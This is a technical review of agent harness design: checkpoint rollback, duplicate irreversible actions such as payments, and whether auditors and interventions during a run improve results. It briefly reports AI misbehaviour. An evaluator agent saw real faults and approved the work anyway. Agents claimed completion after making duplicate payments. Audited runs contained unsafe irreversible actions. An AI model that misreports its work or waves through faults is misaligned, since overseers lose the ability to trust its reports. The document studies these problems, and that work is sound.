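When an agent fails a check late in a long run, it can keep working from the damaged state, start over, or return to a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a repair of Astropy, an astronomy library. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to fix the library's handling of image files and then generate a catalogue of images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed for use in tests and had to stay unchanged.

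The agent that kept going ran the catalogue generator with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. It made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that started over got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. The third agent made the same mistake, then returned to the checkpoint just before it. This restored the original files and kept its repairs, and the agent finished the task with the right setting.

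### What a checkpoint has to contain

| Part of the run | Examples | What can happen if a restore leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions, messages, tool results | The agent relies on conclusions from the abandoned work |
| Files | Code, data, reports | The agent finds changes it has no record of making |
| Processes | Servers, open command lines | A server keeps running the abandoned code |
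| Shared memory | Notes and task lists that several agents read | Other agents build on a result that no longer exists |
| Record of effects | Payments made, messages sent | The agent makes the payment again |

Returning to a checkpoint should restore the context, files, processes and shared memory to the same moment. The record of effects should not be rolled back, because restoring the checkpoint does not undo a payment made after it.

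AgentRewind saves both the context and the files. After every model call and tool call, it stores the state of the working folder in a private Git repository. Restoring a checkpoint deletes files created since then, brings back deleted ones and reverses edits. The harness then starts a fresh process and rebuilds the conversation from a log. It reuses the model replies and tool results recorded there, so nothing from before the checkpoint runs twice.

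AgentRewind doesn't restore processes, outside services or files that hold secrets. Other tools, such as CRIU and, for agent sandboxes, DeltaBox, can save running processes.

In a team, restoring one agent to a checkpoint can make its state inconsistent with the others'. If a research agent goes back to an earlier state after a writing agent has used its report, the writing agent still has the old report. Wang and colleagues mention a system, REVISE, that handles a related problem by redoing only the work that a revision has made invalid. REVISE can do this only if the harness has recorded which results depend on which.

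### Restoring only part of a run

Zhuang and colleagues measured what each part of a restore contributes. Their benchmark, MettleBench, has 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. When an agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one the work fails. The run ends if the work fails the same requirement five times in a row. With AgentRewind, the agent decides whether to go back and how far, and it writes a note to its earlier self about what went wrong. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

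| What the agent could do after a failed submission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start over with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% |
| Return to a checkpoint with context, files and a note | 87.8% |
| The same, but without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| The same, but without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| The same, but without the note | 51.2% |

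Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. When the harness restored only the context, the agent's conversation no longer matched the files. When the agent got no note, it had the same files and conversation as before, and because the researchers had set the model to always choose its most probable output, it was likely to make the same decision again.

MettleBench probably favours rollback. Zhuang and colleagues built it themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, although every task can be solved without rollback. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over. Its lead over continuing is four tasks, which could be chance. On MettleBench with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind completed 51.2%, compared with 43.1% for starting over and 33.7% for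 continuing.

The advantage was small on short tasks and much larger on medium and long ones. But the runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the final success rates don't show which method is best when these are limited. Connecting AgentRewind to a harness took 150 to 300 lines of code.

### Keeping the valid part of a plan

Where a program can check every step, the harness can find the right checkpoint by itself. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) does this for puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. The model writes a program that prints a full list of moves, and a simulator plays them until one breaks the rules. Suppose the thirteenth of 20 moves puts a larger disc on a smaller one. RePoT keeps the first twelve moves and calls the model once more to plan the rest, giving it the position after the twelfth move, the last four moves, the moves now allowed and the error message.

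To test recovery, Mazaheri followed a correct plan for about a third of its length, inserted a wrong action and had the model take over. The table shows how often two models recovered from 550 such errors.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The error message only | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| RePoT's checkpoint, to continue from there | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| The same information, to plan again from the start | 82.4% | 94.5% |

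The benefit came from the information about the state, since both models did at least as well when they used it to start over as when they continued from the checkpoint, and GPT-5.4-mini did much better. But restarting a simulated puzzle takes almost no time, while an agent that starts over may have to repeat hours of work.

RePoT's advantage is smaller when the errors are the model's own. On 775 puzzles, GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning solved 86.3% in one attempt and 96.9% with RePoT. A blind retry, which also allows one extra call, reached 96.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with RePoT than with a blind retry (87.7% against 84.1%), but GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning did worse (61.4% against 68.0%). RePoT used 1.11 to 1.39 times as many model calls as a single attempt.

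The length of the valid part of the plan seems to explain much of this variation. RePoT did best where models produced a long run of valid moves before the first illegal one. But a valid move can still lead away from the solution, and then the agent is better off without it. A preliminary version of RePoT therefore starts over when less than 15% of the plan is valid.

### Letting the agent ask to go back

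Most agents have no simulator that can point to the first bad step. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback. The agent can only explain why it is stuck, and a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, decides whether to go back. The reviewer also reads the run on its own schedule, every four to eight steps by default, or sooner if the run appears to be in trouble.

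If the reviewer orders a rollback, another model call identifies the stretch of the run that probably caused the problem. A separate call then chooses the latest checkpoint in that stretch where the cause is absent, which preserves as much good work as possible.

The harness then has to select what the agent will remember. Suppose an agent in a simulated house takes a key from a drawer, gets stuck, and returns to a point before it opened the drawer. The agent no longer has the key, but it is still useful to know that the key was in the drawer. The method therefore keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the last failure. It leaves out where the agent is and what it has, because the restored checkpoint supplies that.

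Yu and colleagues tested the method, called rollback-induced reflection, on household tasks, simulated science experiments and the GAIA questions. With DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate was 69.4%, compared with 62.9% for the best alternative, an ordinary agent. With two Qwen models, the gains were about three points over the best alternative, a method that writes down lessons but doesn't restore an earlier state. That method did slightly better than rollback-induced reflection on GAIA with the larger Qwen model.

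On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.8% of the time with both rollback and lessons, 70.5% with lessons only and 69.4% with rollback only. Judging by the percentages, there were about 270 tasks, so these gaps could be partly chance. They are consistent with AgentRewind's result that a restore works better with a note. With both rollback and lessons, the agent took about 42 steps and ten extra model calls per task, seven of them reviews, and rolled back slightly less than once per task. Keeping lessons without rollback took eight extra calls, so most of the overhead comes from reviewing the run rather than from rolling back.

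### When a restore repeats the mistake

Restoring a checkpoint can't help if the checkpoint already contains the cause of the failure. Mainly for this reason, a restore would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and in the remaining four it had spread to state that the agent shared with other agents. For example, where a manager agent had garbled the user's question, restoring a team member would only have returned it to the garbled version, so the harness would have had to go back to the manager.

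These numbers are Claude's judgements about a plain restore, and a note about the failure might have saved some of the 56 runs. Zhuang and colleagues tested rollback with notes on 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure. They gave identical copies of the runs to two agents and told both to try a different approach. The agent that could only continue rescued 8% of the runs, and the agent that could also go back rescued 30%.

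The harness also needs a checkpoint from before the fault, but an auditor may approve a faulty state, and the harness then saves it as a good one. If the root error is dozens of steps back, as it often was in LongRCA Bench, a harness that keeps only its latest checkpoint may have no fault-free checkpoint to return to.

### Effects that a restore cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo payments or messages that have already gone out. These actions also cause trouble without a restore, because an agent often can't tell whether its request took effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and other work. The simulation introduced faults into the agents' requests and kept a ledger of what actually happened. The table shows how often the six strongest models performed an action twice, despite instructions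 to do everything exactly once.

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | 8% |
| The service was still processing it when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When a reply is lost, these models check whether the action went through before they retry it. This check fails if the request is still in transit. The agent sends a payment, gets no reply, finds no record of the payment and pays again. The first payment then goes through as well, ninety seconds after the agent sent it.

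Li proves that repeated checking cannot rule out duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can take. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking prevented nearly all duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of runs, and each run took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

Agents can even be safer when they have no records to check. They duplicated 13% of actions on a service without records, compared with about 30% where they could check. Without records, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened.

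The harness can make duplicate actions more likely. Some client software automatically resends a request after a timeout, before the model receives any sign of a problem. When Li switched this on, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In another test, GPT-6 Sol received a message that the harness would verify the outcome before any identical retry. The model then asked the operator less often, and duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect those requests either.

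In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an end check that relies on the agent's report would miss most of them.

### Recognising a repeated request

Services can prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without repeating the action. In Li's simulation, only a few actions accepted these keys at first. After every action that needed a key accepted one, the agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

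However, a retry has to use the same key as the original request. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Both retries with a new key did, as did 68% of the 56 retries where the first request had no key.

Rollback makes it harder to keep the key the same, because the restored agent no longer has the original request and writes another one. The keys in Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, show the problem. The harness computes

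key = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time period)

A hash turns its input into a short code, and almost any change to the input changes the code. Suppose an agent pays a supplier with the reference "Invoice 114", returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, and pays again with the reference "Payment for invoice 114". The different reference produces a different key, so the service processes the request as a new payment. Even an identical request gets a new key if it is sent in a later time period.

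A safer harness ties the key to the purpose of the action, here paying invoice 114, and stores the key outside the checkpoint. Li likewise recommends one fixed key for each intended action, which the model can't replace. The harness should also keep the original request, because Li's billing service, which follows the payment company Stripe's rules, rejects a reused key if the request details have changed. The rejection prevents a double payment, but the agent gets an error unless the harness resends the original request or returns the recorded result.

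### Effect logs, compensation and approval

Many services don't accept keys, so the harness needs its own protection. It can keep an effect log, which records each irreversible action and its result and is never rolled back. Wang and colleagues describe ACRFence, a system that consults such a log after a restore. If the agent requests an action it has already taken, the system can return the recorded result without acting again. The log must be complete, and the harness still has to check with the service about any action whose outcome was unknown at the time.

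A harness can also prepare compensating actions, such as refunds, in advance. The Planarian system records one for each remote change and runs them during a rollback. A refund restores the account's balance but not everything else. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged twice. Some effects, such as an email that someone has read, have no real compensation.

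The most reliable method is to delay the effect. Cordon, another of the systems that Wang and colleagues compare, queues outgoing actions and checks them together before releasing them. Until then, a rollback can simply empty the queue. Delay works well for a report that the agent sends at the end of a task, but less well when the next step depends on the effect, as when an agent must email a supplier and read the answer before ordering anything.

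A person can also approve an action before the harness releases it. The approval should cover the exact request, including the amount and the recipient, as well as the version of any file the request depends on. If the agent returns to a checkpoint and rewrites the request, the harness should require a new approval, because the person approved the old request.

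## Whether interrupting a run improves the final result

An agent with a good auditor and reliable checkpoints can still finish fewer tasks than it would alone, because whenever the harness acts on an alarm, it changes a run that might have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and harm of interventions in *The Intervention Paradox* by running the same tasks with and without them.

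### A critic with good scores and bad results

The critic was a small model with 0.6 billion parameters that predicted at each step whether the run would fail. It was trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA questions, with each step labelled with the final outcome of its run. On unseen tasks, it distinguished steps in failing runs from steps in successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94 (1 is perfect).

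The researchers attached the critic to agents running on three models. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and prompted the agent to reconsider. It could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw predictions and with predictions calibrated to correct overconfidence, making four variants. The table gives the success rates for the best and worst variants.

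| Tasks | Agent's model | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
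| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by 26 points, while GLM-4.7's score did not fall. MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be chance. The largest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where it fails 94% of the time on its own. The evidence for that gain is borderline, since its one-sided p-value is 0.014 and the researchers' correction for trying four variants would require 0.0125.

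### Why the interruptions did harm

On HotPotQA, the interventions turned success into failure only on questions that the agent had answered correctly within its first two steps when working alone. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. The agent alone immediately answered "Gweilo". With the critic, it began to express doubt over three interventions and then gave the answer in Chinese characters, which the grader did not accept.

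Interventions can also trigger more interventions. In one example, the agent had to name the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the answer at once, but the critic interrupted it, so it started a search. The critic flagged the search too, and the agent used up its steps without answering. With the critic, the share of HotPotQA runs in which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

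Interrupting the agents at similar rates had very different effects. Without calibration, the critic interrupted GLM-4.7 about 2.5 times per task and MiniMax-M2.1 about 2.8 times. When the harness responded by undoing actions, GLM-4.7's success rate on HotPotQA stayed the same, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell by 26 points.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to correction and that better prediction would help little. In one of their tests, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 49% of the time with random interventions at the critic's usual rate, 51% with the critic and 57% with no interventions. But this result also suggests that the critic was much less accurate in use than its AUROC implies. In one set of 100 questions, the agent alone got 58 right. With the critic, 78 runs reached the limit of three interventions, so these must have included at least 36 of the 58 questions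 that the agent could answer by itself, a false-alarm rate of at least 62%.

Part of the critic's high score may come from recognising hard tasks, since the test steps came from only 21 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a high AUROC doesn't make interventions safe, but it is weaker evidence about critics that rarely flag sound work. The researchers separately estimated the effect of perfect prediction by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed. On that estimate, success on HotPotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model.

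Several changes to the method failed to turn the losses into gains. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, none of the six alarm thresholds tested beat leaving the agent alone. A more detailed warning, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, which was still below its rate without interruptions. The same change lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%. Allowing interventions only later in the run reduced the harm on HotPotQA but removed the gain on ALFWorld.

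### The balance between rescued and spoiled runs

Whether interventions help on balance depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of runs that succeed without intervention.
- h is the share of failing runs that the auditor flags.
- f is the share of succeeding runs that it flags.
- r is the share of flagged failures that the intervention rescues.
- d is the share of flagged successes that it spoils.

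Failing runs make up 1 − p of the total. The auditor flags h of them, and the intervention rescues r of those. The same reasoning applies to the runs that would have succeeded, so the change in the success rate is

gain = (1 − p)·h·r − p·f·d

The gain is positive when p is below hr/(hr + fd). Vasudev and colleagues use an equivalent formula, but their p is the failure rate, and their recovery and disruption rates correspond to hr and fd here.

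Suppose an auditor flags 80% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, and intervening turns 20% of the flagged failures into successes and half of the flagged successes into failures. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time without intervention, intervening raises the success rate by 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.7 percentage points. If the agent already succeeds 90% of the time, intervening lowers the success rate by 2.9 points. The table shows the effect of improving one part of this invented example.

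| Change to the example | Gain at p = 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9.7 | +5.5 | +1.3 | −2.9 | 76% |
| Twice as many rescues (r = 0.4) | +20.9 | +13.5 | +6.1 | −1.3 | 86% |
| A fifth of the false alarms (f = 0.02) | +10.9 | +7.5 | +4.1 | +0.7 | 94% |
| Perfect detection (h = 1, f = 0) | +14.0 | +10.0 | +6.0 | +2.0 | None |

When an agent is weak, the developer gains most from better repairs. As agents get stronger, reducing false alarms matters more, and even perfect detection can add only a little because few failures remain to be fixed. The same auditor that improved a weaker model's results may therefore harm those of a stronger one.

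General models used as judges can have very high false-alarm rates. Rahman and colleagues gave six of them complete records of software-engineering runs and asked whether each run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the correct runs but only 32% of the failed ones. With r and d as in the example, intervening on GPT-5.5's verdicts would do harm once the agent's success rate exceeds 37%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the threshold is 43%. Current agents exceed both thresholds, solving about three quarters of such tasks. An auditor working during a run would also have less evidence than these judges.

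The value of d depends on how the harness responds to an alarm. If it stops every flagged run, it loses all those that would have succeeded, so d is 1 and r is 0. This is why Sadhuka and colleagues calculated that stopping at each alarm would lower accuracy on their mathematics problems. If the harness only logs the alarm, d and r are both 0. A short reminder probably gives a d between 0 and 1.

### A pilot before deployment

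Because these rates vary widely between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. The developer runs each task with and without interventions, then counts how many failures became successes and how many successes became failures. The developer should turn interventions on only if the agent's failure rate is safely above the break-even point.

In the pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the agent failed 89% of the time without intervention. Interventions turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures, so they would raise the overall success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time without them. The researchers predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed a small one.

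A 50-task pilot gives only a rough estimate. It can help avoid a large loss, but it is a poor way to confirm a gain of two or three points. The published rates are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, in which interventions rescued 16 and spoiled nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 26-point loss would be easier to detect because it would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks.

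Agents' results also vary between attempts without any interventions. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of single attempts, while at least one of two attempts succeeded on 68% of questions. So on a second attempt at 100 questions, about 11 wrong answers would become right and about 11 right answers would become wrong. In the 100 questions described above, the interventions seemed to rescue seven runs and spoil 11, which is no more than ordinary variation could produce. A developer can measure this variation by running the pilot tasks a second time without interventions and comparing the counts.

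The pilot also has to use the agent that the developer plans to deploy and the kind of task it will do. Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether rates from one domain predict the effect in another, and they think it unlikely that they do.

### Repairs that raised success

Interventions work better when the check raises few false alarms and gives the agent specific information. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested repairs on agents that look up figures with tools and report a total. One check recomputes the total from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. If either check fails, the harness returns the agent to the last step that gathered facts and lets it continue from there.

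Across 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. The repairs fixed 25 failing runs and broke none, because the rules had flagged no correct run. This made f zero in the formula, so the second term was also zero.

Dubey also measured how many failures an ordinary second attempt would have rescued. A blind retry, which returned the agent to the same point without any explanation, rescued 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45%. Adding the details of the finding, which often included the correct total, rescued 36%, so the agent apparently gained nothing from seeing the answer. Of the five kinds of help tested, only naming the failed check did significantly better than a blind retry after correction for multiple comparisons.

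Both rules can check only a complete answer, so this experiment supports checking at the end and then rolling back part of the run, not interrupting unfinished work. Dubey tested real interruptions on a smaller scale, in 25 live runs with planted faults. Retries corrected four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal. They didn't help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result again. Stopping a looping run after ten steps instead of 30 saved 20 steps but didn't complete the task.

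*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a diagnosis after a failed run with reminders during the next attempt. The paper tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. An agent running on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of the 261 tasks, and each repair method then had up to three more attempts at those 123.

In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left the amount out of the deposit request, so the deposit failed, the agent could not close the account, and it kept repeating the faulty call. When asked to find its own mistake, it said the account information was wrong. AgentTether instead builds a graph linking each decision in the record to the earlier results it depended on, and looks for parts of the graph that differ from normal runs. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then explains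 the cause and suggests recovery steps, and AgentTether turns these into instructions for the next attempt.

During that attempt, AgentTether watches for repeated calls, drift from the task and corrections the agent has not yet made. When it finds a problem, it usually adds a short reminder to the next tool result. It waits between reminders and stops once the agent has made all the required corrections. The table compares the methods, with tokens and time averaged over the failed tasks.

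| Help for the next attempt | Tasks repaired | Banking tasks repaired | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind retry) | 43.1% | 26.5% | 1,376,000 | 16.3 |
| The evaluator's verdict | 39.0% | 20.5% | 1,387,000 | 13.2 |
| The agent's own reflection | 44.7% | 26.5% | 1,356,000 | 14.7 |
| Diagnosis at the start | 60.2% | 47.0% | 1,153,000 | 13.5 |
| Diagnosis and reminders | 69.1% | 59.0% | 1,197,000 | 15.6 |

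Reminders helped because agents gradually stopped following instructions they had received only at the start. In 173 attempts with a diagnosis but no reminders, 71% of the agents were still following the instructions at the fifth tool call, but fewer than half were still following them after the thirteenth.

Interruptions did some harm here too. With reminders, the agent completed 16 tasks that it had failed with a diagnosis alone, but it failed five that it had previously repaired. It received an average of 29 reminders in the three banking tasks it lost, and an average of 11 in the 13 banking tasks it gained. Hard tasks may simply lead to more reminders, but the logs also show agents making new plans instead of carrying out a required action after repeated reminders about it. With GPT-5.4 on the banking tasks, the repair rate was 65.1% with reminders and 60.5% without them, a difference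 of only four tasks that could be due to chance.

The benefit also depends on a good diagnosis. When the researchers removed the component trained on normal runs, the repair rate fell to 46.3%, barely above the rate for blind retries, even though the agent still received reminders.

These results don't show what would happen if AgentTether supervised every run. The researchers used only tasks that the benchmark had already marked as failures, so p was zero and there were no successful first attempts to spoil. In ordinary use, the harness would have to detect the failures itself.

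### Choosing among finished runs

A harness can let the agent make several complete attempts without interruption and keep the best one. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that always choosing the better of two runs would raise the three models' success on HotPotQA by 6.7 to 11 points, more than perfectly targeted interventions would. But this requires twice as many runs and a perfect judge. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, their critic picked the successful one in seven of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and two of eight for Qwen-3-8B.

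Rahman and colleagues got better results from Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters that they trained on 1,904 runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. The training reward multiplied Scout's score for finding wrong steps by its score for leaving correct ones alone, so it couldn't do well by accepting everything, even though most steps are correct.

Scout estimates the probability that each finished run is correct, and the harness keeps the run with the highest estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs per task, this raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among the same runs. On 500 software repairs, with about three runs per task, Scout's choices reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a set of tasks from bioinformatics,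 a field absent from Scout's training data, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2% with 16 runs per task.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also catch the first mistake during a run, but they tested these gains only on finished runs. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment, so making several attempts doesn't suit an agent that sends emails or moves money. The method doesn't prevent damage during a run either. In the runs they audited, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some of these runs had passed their final tests.

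### Moving the evaluator as the model improves

In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers had built applications with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator used it through a browser and reported faults. With Claude Opus 4.5, the generator worked on one feature at a time, and the evaluator graded each stage. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on the criteria the evaluator would test. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any part of the grading, the generator had to revise it.

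The engineer gave the same request to a single agent. Its program looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a working game, though it still had faults, including a wall that the player could not get past. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much.

This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, so the three agents were also attempting a larger program. The engineer judged the results personally and compared only one program from each system.

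The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

When Claude Opus 4.6 became available, the engineer removed the stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The generator could then fix the faults the evaluator reported and resubmit the work. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked for more than two hours before its first evaluation. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

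Anthropic reports that with the new model, the evaluator was unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone, but still useful for harder parts. This fits the formula, since a more reliable agent leaves fewer failures to rescue. Developers should therefore retest whether a check is worth running when they change the agent's model, and test it separately on their hardest tasks, where the agent may still fail often enough to need it.

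### Step checks on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues, who derived the checkpoint formula, provide some evidence from a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On the 70 chains of linked mathematics problems, they also recorded whether the model got every intermediate answer right.

| How the model worked | Every answer right | Last answer right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem at a time, with a check after each | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |
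| One problem at a time, with the full history and no checks | 65 of 70 | 67 of 70 | 35,124 |
| The whole chain in one call | 64 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |

The six-chain lead over the single call is probably not due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, all six differences would favour the same method only about 3% of the time. The five-chain lead over the unchecked step-by-step method is less certain, because the corresponding probability is about 6%.

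The checks may not be the cause in either case, because the checked version also had much shorter prompts, which included only the earlier answers needed for the current problem. To isolate the effect of checking, a study would need to compare versions with and without checks that use the same short prompts.

The intermediate answers also contain errors that an end check would miss. In two of the unchecked step-by-step chains and at least one of the single-call chains, the model got the last answer right despite an earlier error. Such an error does no harm if a user needs only the last answer, but it passes to any agent that uses the intermediate results.

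### Comparisons at equal budget

None of these experiments compares an in-run check with an end check on the same tasks and the same budget. Vasudev and colleagues compare interventions with a single unassisted run, and their estimate for choosing between finished runs assumes two runs. Scout chose among 3 to 16 runs, while the baseline had one. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics test, the checked chains used about two and a half times as many input tokens as the single calls. BRA-Audit brought sabotaged teams back to the level of sound ones, but the published results don't include a team with only an end check.

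AgentTether comes closer, because the reminders added only about 4% to the tokens and 16% to the time of repairs that began with a diagnosis. Every method in that comparison started after a complete failed run, so the results support reminders during a retry but do not show whether a harness should interrupt a first attempt.

The SWE-VERIFIER experiment is still the most direct comparison of checking during a run with checking after it. Its selective checks during the run did at least as well as choosing among three finished runs, at less than a third of the cost, though part of this advantage came from the weakness of the judge that chose among the finished runs. The verifier also chose between commands before any of them ran, which probably disturbs an agent less than undoing its work or telling it that it may be failing.

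The selective checks added 9% to the cost of a run. The same money would pay for repeating about one task in eleven after an end check, ignoring the cost of the check itself. If the check selected only failed runs and a fifth of the repeats succeeded, this would add about 1.8 percentage points, compared with the 1.7 that the verifier added in the experiment.
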